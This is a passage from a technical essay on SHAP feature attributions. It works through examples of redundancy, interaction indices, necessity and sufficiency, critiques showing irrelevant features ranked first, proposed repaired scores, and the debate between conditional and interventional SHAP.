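According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), this equal division of interactions is what characterizes the Shapley value. More computation therefore cannot remove the ambiguity.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which redundancy also causes words to be ranked in the wrong order. A hypothetical model scores the sentiment of a film review, returning 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9.

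| Word | SHAP score | Effect of deleting the word |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| nice | 0.37 | 0 |
| very | 0.12 | 0.2 |

"Nice" scores three times as high as "very", even though deleting "nice" doesn't change the model's output and no minimal set of words sufficient for an output of 0.9 includes it. Most of its score comes from versions of the review without "good", where the model relies on "nice" instead.

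### What interaction scores reveal

A score for each pair of features can tell the maximum from the product. The Shapley interaction index, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) attributes to Grabisch and Roubens, compares the effect of adding two features together with the sum of their separate effects, and averages the difference over sets S of the other features:

φᵢⱼ = Σ u(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

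with u(S) = |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!

The index is positive when two features complement each other and negative when they are redundant. For x₁ and x₂, the bracketed term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with the maximum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 with the product, whether or not x₃ is present. The index is 0 for both pairs that include x₃.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives a simpler interpretation of the index, as the Shapley value of feature i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. For the maximum of x₁ and x₂, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 when x₂ is always present and 1 when x₂ is always absent, so the index is −1.

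If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the two kinds of score together give the replacement effect:

R̄ᵢ = φᵢ + ½ Σ φᵢⱼ

This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the maximum and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the product. It takes more work than a plain ranking, since ten features form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. The index also lacks completeness, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes, because the single-feature scores already add up to the full total. For the maximum, adding the pair scores would change the sum from 1.1 to 0.1.

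Pair scores can still miss redundancy among three features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no features equal 1, and all three equal 1 for the input being explained. Each feature has a SHAP score of 1/3. Replacing one feature has no effect, but replacing any two lowers the output to 0. For any pair, the bracket is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the index is 0. The additive model (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 has the same single and pair scores, but each replacement lowers its output by 1/3. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets this kind of interaction score as synergy minus redundancy, which is why the two can cancel.

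Scores for larger groups of features resolve such cases. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to n features. When n is the total number of features, they break the prediction down exactly. In that breakdown, the voting model has an effect of 1 for each pair and a three-way effect of −2, while the additive model has only main effects.

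### Necessity and sufficiency

For yes-or-no predictions, the maximum and the product differ in whether features are sufficient or necessary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines both terms using a formal theory of causation. A feature's value is necessary for a prediction if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient if keeping it guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, and both are 1. If a model answers yes when max(x₁, x₂) = 1, each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it answers yes when x₁·x₂ = 1, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

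Few features of a trained model are fully necessary or fully sufficient for a prediction, so Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues measure each property as a fraction. A feature's degree of necessity is the fraction of changes to that feature alone that alter the prediction. Its degree of sufficiency is the fraction of settings of the other features that leave the prediction the same when this feature is held fixed.

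Interventional SHAP has an exact link to both fractions if the analyst explains the yes-or-no answer itself, coded 1 and 0, and the answer is yes. In that case v(S) is the share of reference rows for which the answer stays yes when the features in S keep their values, which is the degree of sufficiency of S. A feature's score is therefore its average contribution to the sufficiency of a set, as *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) observes. When the set contains all the other features, that contribution equals the feature's degree of necessity. With two features, the score is

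φᵢ = ½ · necessity + ½ · (sufficiency − average prediction)

With (0,0) as the only reference row, the average prediction is 0. A feature that is sufficient but unnecessary scores ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, and one that is necessary but insufficient gets the same score, ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. When the model has d features, necessity has a weight of only 1/d.

### How often top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient

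Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also measured both properties on trained models. They used three datasets:

- Adult-Income, from the 1994 US census, with 8 features and the task of predicting whether a person earns over $50,000
- LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, with 8 features and the task of predicting repayment
- German-Credit, with 20 features and the task of separating good credit risks from bad ones

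They trained the models in PyTorch and used both SHAP and LIME to rank the features of 200 test cases per dataset.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity by searching for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. One search method, from Wachter and colleagues, seeks the input closest to the original that gets the desired prediction. The other, DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), seeks several at once, with a preference for sets whose members differ from each other. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues requested between one and eight counterfactuals per case and allowed the search to change only the feature ranked first, second or third. The necessity score is the percentage of requested counterfactuals that the search found, counting only distinct ones. To measure sufficiency, they held the ranked feature fixed, let all the others change,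 and recorded how far the success rate fell below that of an unrestricted search.

In German-Credit, each of the top three features had a necessity of at most 50 per cent, and often below 30 per cent. The search almost always succeeded when it could change all the features outside the top three. The pattern was weaker in Adult-Income. LendingClub has one dominant feature, the company's loan grade, which LIME ranked first in 98 per cent of cases and SHAP in 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced one counterfactual, but the success rate fell as more were requested. Sufficiency was near zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit. In LendingClub it stayed below 20 per cent with DiCE, even for the top feature.

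The order within the top three matched necessity better. For SHAP, higher-ranked features were generally more necessary on all three datasets and on a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. On the hospital data, LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second.

The low percentages partly reflect how the test works. In German-Credit, the test compares one feature with 17 that can all change together. Counting only distinct counterfactuals also limits what a feature with few values can score. A yes-or-no feature has one alternative value, so it can supply at most one of eight requested counterfactuals, or 12.5 per cent. Loan grade has seven levels, so it can supply at most six, or 75 per cent. The sufficiency measure is equally strict, because a feature scores zero if the search can still find enough changes to other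 features, however unusual they are.

The choice of reference data may also have hurt SHAP. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues used a single row of median values to save computation, and they acknowledge that this could limit SHAP's performance. In one of their examples, a model outputs yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the input is (1,1). Lowering x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 changes the output, so both features are necessary. SHAP scores them 0.69 and 0.28 with the whole training set as reference data, but 1 and 0 with medians. x₂ scores 0 because setting it to its median of 0.5 puts the sum exactly on the threshold, where the output is still yes.

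These early results, from 2021, come from mostly small datasets. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, later tested models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They compared a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a weighted vote of all three on 101 test sites. They changed one feature at a time, rather than searching for counterfactuals, and counted how often the prediction flipped. For sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a reference site into sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many switched to match.

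The SHAP order matched the order of sufficiency in all four models, but in naive Bayes and the weighted vote, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first. These two mismatches are related because naive Bayes has five-sevenths of the weight in the vote. Naive Bayes is additive in log odds, so the mismatch can occur without complicated interactions inside the model. A decision threshold is enough to make features redundant. For example, a model that outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 still outputs yes if either feature in the input (1,1) is changed to 0, just as the maximum stays at 1.

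*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares an equal split of interactions with a method that can divide them unequally, using counterfactuals that would raise the scores of 138 low-scoring German Credit applicants. The two methods ranked the same features first in 87.7 per cent of cases, but the counterfactuals changed only about 2.5 features on average, which left little room for the order to differ.

### Scores before and after a change

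Another way to look for interactions is to compare an input's SHAP scores with those of its counterfactuals. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) do this in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* to find out how stable the scores are, because they are concerned that small, realistic changes to an input can shift the scores a lot. For each input, they run DiCE with several random seeds, pool the results, remove duplicates and keep the K nearest counterfactuals. They then compute SHAP scores in log odds for the original and the counterfactuals, using the same reference data throughout, and measure how far each feature's score moves. They apply this to logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree on four datasets from fairness research, and compare the stability of explanations between groups of people.

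Some of this movement is unavoidable. Because the reference data stay the same, completeness requires the shifts in the scores to add up to the change in log odds. In a logistic regression, each feature's score moves by its coefficient times the change in its value, so features whose values don't change keep the same scores. A large shift in such a model shows only that it responds strongly to the change.

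When features interact, changing one feature can also change the score of another. At the input (1,1), x₂ has a score of 0.5 with both the product and the maximum. If x₁ changes to 0, the score of x₂ falls to 0 with the product and rises to 1 with the maximum, so comparing the scores before and after the change distinguishes the two functions. But a study restricted to counterfactuals would miss the rise, because changing x₁ alone leaves the maximum at 1 and so does not produce a counterfactual.

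### Credit for redundant causes

Giving 0.5 to a feature with no replacement effect is reasonable if the goal is to divide credit. Shapley's formula avoids two problems that would arise if each feature's credit were its replacement effect. Two redundant features would get no credit for an output they produce. With the product, each feature would get credit for the full output, so the total credit would be twice the output.

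People's intuitions may also support the formula. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide a sum of money among three people, where the sum depended on the highest of their scores, 5, 4 and 0. According to Camburu and colleagues, all the participants chose 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The replacement effects are 1, 0 and 0, so dividing the money by them would leave four of the five units unassigned. Camburu and colleagues caution that Lundberg and Lee report neither the number of participants nor the instructions they received.

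SHAP values are less useful to someone who wants a different outcome. If income and loan amount rank highest for a refused loan application, the applicant still doesn't know whether changing one would be enough or both must change, as Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) note in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*.

Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the credit at all in some cases. Their example is a beetle that grows longer wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. If it has both mutations, neither one is necessary for the longer wings, but the temperature is. They argue that people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, and that splitting the outcome additively among the three causes conflicts with this preference.

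The SHAP ranking nevertheless puts the temperature first. Against a reference in which all three causes are absent, the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, while the replacement effects are 1, 0 and 0. In a yes-or-no model with a single reference point, a necessary feature always scores higher than an unnecessary one if the reference gives a no, the input gives a yes, and restoring one of the input's values never turns a yes back into a no. This is because no set of features can produce a yes without the necessary one. The guarantee does not cover max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃, whose output is a quantity. Replacing x₃ always lowers that output, but only by 0.1.

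## An irrelevant feature ranked first

A necessary feature can lose its top rank if restoring one of the input's values can turn a yes back into a no. A feature that makes no difference to the prediction may then rank first. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on logic-based explanation, argue that such cases make SHAP scores unfit for ranking features. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they first compared the shap package's output with exact scores and found that the two almost never put the features in the same order. But their main objection is to the exact scores, so better estimation would not resolve it. Their examples treat all inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent and the interventional and conditional scores identical.

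### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the prediction. It is minimal if dropping any one feature would remove the guarantee. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

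One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. If x₁ = 1 the output equals x₂, and if x₁ = 0 it equals x₃. At the input (1,0,1) the output is 0, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. At (1,1,1) the set {x₂, x₃} is also minimal and sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The minimal sufficient sets are then {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. A feature can therefore be relevant to one prediction and irrelevant to another by the same model.

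Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the prediction. If it did, every sufficient set would have to include that feature, so it would be relevant. Similarly, if changing several features together changes the prediction, and changing only some of them could not, each one belongs to some minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature is therefore never a necessary part of a change that alters the prediction. However, a feature that has no effect when changed alone can still be relevant, as redundant features are.

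When the output is a quantity, the definitions need a tolerance δ, which can be zero. Two outputs count as the same prediction if they differ by at most δ.

### A function with four values

Take two features that can each be 0 or 1, and let

f(1,1) = 1,  f(0,1) = 1,  f(1,0) = 2,  f(0,0) = −2

At the input (1,1), the model outputs 1. If x₂ stays at 1, changing x₁ does not affect the output, so {x₂} is sufficient. The set {x₁} is not sufficient, because changing x₂ while x₁ stays at 1 can raise the output to 2. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂}, which makes x₁ irrelevant.

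With all four inputs equally likely, the values of the sets are:

| Features kept | Outputs averaged | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 2, −2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The scores follow from the Shapley formula:

φ₁ = ½ · (1.5 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1.5) = 0

SHAP ranks the irrelevant feature, x₁, first and gives x₂ a score of zero. The score of x₁ comes entirely from the ordering in which x₁ is added before x₂, while x₂ still has a random value. In that ordering, x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 1, but when x₂ has been replaced with 0, fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output from 0 to 2. This ordering is one of two, and x₂ is 0 half of the time, so the score of x₁ is ½ · ½ · 2 = 0.5.

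The score of x₂ is zero because its scores against two of the reference rows cancel. Against the row (0,0), the scores of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1. Against (1,0) they are 0 and −1, and against the other two rows both are 0. Averaging over the four rows gives 0.5 and 0. The average replacement effects are 0 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, so the signed scores put the features in the same order as the signed effects, as they must with two features. Ranking by absolute score is wrong here because it puts x₁ first, although x₂ has the larger absolute effect.

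It also depends on the reference data. Suppose the features are independent, x₁ is 0 in a share p of the rows, and x₂ is 0 in a share q. Then

φ₁ = 2pq,  φ₂ = −q(1 − 2p)

and x₂ ranks first whenever p is below a quarter. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the scores are 0.1 and −0.4. Making x₁ = 0 rarer corrects the order, although the share of such rows has no bearing on what happens when someone changes x₁ at (1,1).

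*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents a family of functions that includes this one with its two features swapped. In the general version, the outputs 2 and −2 become 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, where α is any nonzero number. The relevant feature always scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores α, so the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

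### A decision tree with four features

A yes-or-no model can have the same problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise.

At the input (0,0,0,0) the output is 0. Changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone turns it into 1, so all three are necessary. Together they are also sufficient, because the output stays at 0 for either value of x₁ as long as the other three are 0. That makes x₁ irrelevant. Its SHAP score is an average over eight sets:

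| Other features already kept | Number of sets | Change when x₁ joins | Weight of each set | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
| one | 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| two | 3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a score of 11/64, or about 0.172, for x₁. Each of the other features scores −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Only the last row of the table fixes x₂, x₃ and x₄ at their actual values, and its contribution is zero. In the other rows at least one of those features is random, and fixing x₁ at 0 then makes an output of 1 more likely.

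The ranking discards the signs of the scores, which contain some information. The output of 0 is below the average of 3/16, and the negative scores of x₂, x₃ and x₄ correctly indicate that these features lower it. The positive score of x₁ means that x₁ = 0 favours the opposite output on average. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this as a defence of the ranking, since x₁ plays no part in either fixing the output at 0 or changing it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

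### More features and smoother models

An irrelevant feature can also rank first in larger functions. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a Boolean function (one whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1) and an input at which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. They also prove that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score with any number of features from three upwards, and that a relevant feature can score exactly zero with any odd number from three upwards. With any even number from four upwards, these last two errors can occur at the same input.

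The proofs take two smaller functions and add a new feature that switches between them. In the decision tree, this feature is x₁. If x₁ = 0, the output depends on whether exactly one of the other features equals 1, and if x₁ = 1, the output is always 0. Both functions return 0 at the input being explained, so switching makes no difference there. But their averages differ, and SHAP gives x₁ credit for the difference.

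The error can grow with the number of features. Suppose the same rule has ten features and outputs 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other nine equals 1. At the input where all ten are 0, changing any of the nine alone changes the output. Yet each of the nine scores about −0.012, while the irrelevant x₁ scores 0.099, about eight times as large in magnitude. The nine have small scores because their positive and negative effects partly cancel. Fixing one of them at 0 makes "exactly one" more likely when many of the others are still random, since usually more than one equals 1, but rules it out when the others are already fixed at 0.

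A different objection applies to models with more than two classes, because SHAP has to average the class labels as if they were quantities. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a three-feature tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. One feature is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction but scores 0, while the two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.5. If the labels are only names, replacing 7 with 2 would change the scores without changing the classes.

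Létoffé and colleagues (2024) answer this objection with regression models, whose outputs are real quantities. Their strongest example is Lipschitz-continuous, so its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. Engineers often favour such models because a small disturbance of the input cannot make the output jump. The example has two features that range from 0 to 2, and the input is (1,1). Along the line x₁ = 1, the output is 1 for every value of x₂, so x₂ is irrelevant. Away from that line, x₂ has an effect, and they choose the slopes so that the four set values match those of the family above. As before, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores α.

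This model's output changes with small changes in x₁ but not with any change in x₂, so SHAP gets both features wrong even for local sensitivity. However, a higher score for x₂ requires a steeper function. The steepest slope in x₁ is 1 + 28|α|, so limiting the slope limits the error within this family. Létoffé and colleagues also outline how to round off the function's corners to give it any desired number of derivatives without changing the scores.

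### How common the problem is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every Boolean function of four features except the two constant ones. That makes 65,534 functions with 16 possible inputs each, or 1,048,544 predictions.

| What happens | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
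| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| One feature is irrelevant with a nonzero score and another is relevant with a zero score | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasize the percentages of functions affected. These make the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction, because a function counts as affected if the problem occurs for just one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 predictions, or about one in 630.

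The most common error, giving an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, is also the mildest. In the model where x₁ selects x₂ or x₃, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ at (1,0,1) are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. The irrelevant x₃ ranks last in absolute value, so someone who looked only at the order would not be misled.

Neither column estimates how often the problem occurs in practice. The count weights every truth table equally, and most truth tables have no simple pattern, whereas trained models usually have a good deal of structure. In an additive model, an irrelevant feature always scores zero if the tolerance is zero. If its term varied, changing that feature alone could alter the output, which would make it necessary. However, the count leaves out models with dozens of features or many possible outputs, where there is more room for interaction.

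### Whether importance must follow relevance

Critics consider a measure of importance wrong if it ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang argue from Occam's razor that there is never a reason to mention an irrelevant feature, because any sufficient set that includes it contains a smaller sufficient set without it. They also point to promises made by advocates of Shapley explanations. In an early paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) assure readers that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

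That promise holds if "influence" is meant as in Shapley's theory, where a feature gets zero if adding it to any set S leaves v(S) unchanged. In the four-value function, x₁ does change v(S), because x₁ moves the output between −2 and 2 when x₂ = 0. The promise fails only if "influence on the prediction" means influence at the given values of the other features, which is probably how most readers would understand it.

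A defender can add that SHAP divides credit for the gap between the prediction and the average, and is not defined in terms of sufficient sets. In the example the gap is 1 − 0.5, and the average is low because the output at (0,0) is −2. Knowing that x₁ = 1 rules out that output and leaves an output of 2 possible, so it is reasonable to give x₁ some credit for the above-average output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) dismisses this type of defence, arguing that if a feature that serves no purpose in any explanation gets the largest score, the scores will mislead people whatever meaning they are given.

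The argument is too sweeping, because relevance treats all outputs other than the original as equivalent, and people may want to know which new output results. Lowering the four-value function's output from 1 to −2 requires changing both features, so x₁ matters a great deal to anyone who cares about the new value. A group deletion test would also detect x₁'s effect, because setting x₂ to 0 raises the output by 1, but setting both features to 0 lowers it by 3.

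Relevance also depends on the tolerance δ. If δ is below 1, x₁ is irrelevant at (1,1). If δ is exactly 1, an output of 2 counts as the same prediction as 1, so keeping x₁ = 1 is sufficient and x₁ becomes relevant. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics themselves (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) use a regression tree that outputs 1 for the input being explained and 1.5 or −0.5 elsewhere, with a tolerance of 0.5. By their definition, 1.5 counts as the same prediction as 1, so the feature they call irrelevant is relevant. Any smaller tolerance fixes the example, but someone has to choose the tolerance when outputs are real-valued.

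The defence does not justify the usual reading of a SHAP ranking. Someone who changes x₁ because it ranks first will find that the output stays the same, and someone who ignores x₂ because it scores zero will overlook the only feature that can change the output by itself. The examples show that a SHAP ranking is not guaranteed to identify which features change the output or which can be ignored. Marques-Silva and Huang imply that dividing credit over a distribution is a mistake when they call the concept fundamentally flawed, but the examples don't show this.

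### Changing what a set of features is worth

The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues argue that the value function v is at fault, and they propose changing it while keeping Shapley's formula. In the main version of their proposal, v(S) is 1 if the feature set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

The repaired score works much like the Shapley–Shubik index, which political scientists have long used to measure voting power. The index counts how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and the repaired score counts how often a feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so every change is 0 or 1 and no changes cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Scores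 are never negative, so an irrelevant feature always ranks below every relevant one.

The repair corrects both of the worked examples, but it also changes a ranking that was already right:

| Model and input | SHAP scores | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four-value function at (1,1) | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Decision tree at (0,0,0,0) | 0.172, and −0.120 for each of the others | 0, and 1/3 for each of the others |
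| x₁ + 100·x₂ at (1,1), each feature 0 or 1 | 0.5, 50 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last row, both features are necessary if the tolerance is zero, so they tie, even though changing x₂ moves the output a hundred times as far as changing x₁. With a tolerance of 1, the repaired scores are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which restores the order but hides the effect of x₁. The scores deliberately ignore the size of a change, because Létoffé and colleagues require them to stay the same when someone renumbers the outputs, as long as every output that differed from the prediction still does. That requirement makes sense for class labels but not for prices or probabilities.

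The repaired scores always add up to 1 rather than to the gap between the prediction and the average, and they are unsigned, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. They also don't distinguish redundant features from complementary ones. For a yes-or-no model at (1,1), both max(x₁, x₂) and x₁·x₂ give each feature a repaired score of ½, the same as its SHAP score against (0,0). A high repaired score is therefore no better evidence than a high SHAP score that changing the feature alone would matter. The repair helps at the bottom of the ranking, where a score of zero now guarantees that changing the feature alone has no effect.

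### What the repair costs

Exact repaired scores are hard to compute. For certain logical circuits, including those that represent binary decision trees, known algorithms compute ordinary SHAP scores in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard for the same circuits, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The repaired scores are guaranteed to show which features are irrelevant, and deciding that is already NP-complete for these circuits. Huang and Marques-Silva had warned in 2023 that any score with this guarantee would be hard to compute for the same reason.

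If the model is a truth table, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table doubles with each added yes-or-no feature, so with 30 features it has more than a billion rows.

Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, called sSHAP. It replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if the output counts as the same prediction as the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary shap package on that function. The extra running time is negligible. They tested it on 112 inputs across six small decision trees, each with more than two possible outputs. The ordinary package ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. The trees came from the critics' earlier work, which used them to demonstrate the problem, so 43 out of 112 is not a typical rate.

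The version that takes less computation has no such guarantee. It cannot help when the model's output is 0 or 1, because the new function is then either the model itself or the model with its outputs flipped, and the scores' absolute values stay the same. For the decision tree with four features, exact sSHAP scores would be −0.172 for x₁ and 0.120 for each of the others, so x₁, the irrelevant feature, would still rank first.

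*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) outlines a way to estimate the full repaired scores, which it describes as practically efficient and supports with preliminary experiments. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues also allows explanations that use only a sample of the model's inputs and outputs. This avoids reasoning about the whole model, but a set of features that is sufficient for every input in the sample may not be sufficient for inputs outside it.

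An analyst who only wants to know whether a top-ranked feature is irrelevant may not need the repaired scores. For a decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can list every minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. A feature that appears in none of these sets is irrelevant. The analyst can run this check alongside an ordinary SHAP ranking and so keep the sizes and signs that the repaired scores discard.

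## A correlated feature the model never uses

In the examples that Huang and Marques-Silva constructed, the irrelevant feature can still change the output at some other input. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores everywhere. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two features that can each be 0 or 1. The second is an exact copy of the first, both values are equally likely, and the model is

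f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

At the input (1,1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5. The two versions of SHAP disagree about the value of only one set:

| Features kept | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

With only x₂ kept, conditional SHAP draws x₁ from the rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is 1 in all of them. Interventional SHAP draws x₁ from every row, so it gets 0 half of the time. The conditional scores are

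φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ · (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0

Replacing x₁ with values from the reference data lowers the output by 0.5 on average, and replacing x₂ never changes it. The interventional scores match these effects exactly, while the conditional scores are equal for the two features.

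An imperfect copy can even rank first. Keep the same model, but let the features be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional scores are then

φ₁ = x₁ − ½ρx₂,  φ₂ = ½ρx₂

With ρ = 0.8 and the input (1,2), x₁ scores 0.2 and x₂ scores 0.8. If we know only that x₂ = 2, the expected output rises from its average of 0 to 1.6, and x₂'s score is half of that increase.

### The argument for the interventional version

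The conditional score of 0.25 for x₂ is consistent with Shapley's theory, because adding x₂ to the empty set raises the value function v from 0.5 to 1. Janzing and colleagues object that a person explaining a model f cares about f, not v.

Their main argument is causal. They distinguish the real attributes of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The real attributes may influence each other or have a common cause, so observing one of them is evidence about the rest. But the program computes its output only from the numbers entered, and a user can change one number and leave the others alone. To find the effect of setting the inputs in S, one should therefore fix them and let the other inputs vary as they usually do:

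E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Y is the output, and "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The calculation requires only one causal assumption, that the inputs determine the output, so the analyst doesn't need to know how age affects years of employment in the real world.

Janzing and colleagues also run experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. They take βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct score, compare both versions with it, and find the interventional scores closer. This adds little to the causal argument, because that formula is the interventional score of a linear model. The experiments can show how accurately the software estimates the formula, but not whether the formula is the right target.

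### The argument for the conditional version

Kumar and colleagues call the disagreement the "indirect influence debate" and think both versions have serious problems. One argument for conditional SHAP is that it keeps inputs realistic, whereas the interventional calculation above runs the model at (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the data.

In redlining, lenders refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood served as a proxy for race. An auditor may want a score that credits race even if the model never receives it as an input, and conditional SHAP can provide one. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and others that supports crediting such a feature, and work by Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

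Chen and colleagues used health data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gives body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero score and reduces the relative importance of the other four features. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could help reveal a hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they note that analysts can also look for proxies by checking the correlations directly. A nonzero score alone is weak evidence of bias, since any feature correlated with the model's inputs can receive one.

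The health example also illustrates an objection that Kumar and colleagues raise. Conditional SHAP can give nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use, so the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the input (1,1), the scores are 1.5 and 2. If the analyst adds x₃, an exact copy of x₂, the conditional scores become 1.5, 1 and 1. x₂ drops from first to a tie for last, although the model hasn't changed.

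When features interact, the copies' scores don't add up to the original feature's score. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1,1), each feature scores 0.375. After the analyst adds a copy of x₂, x₁ scores 0.417 and the two copies score 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different figures if one counts a sensitive feature and its duplicate separately.

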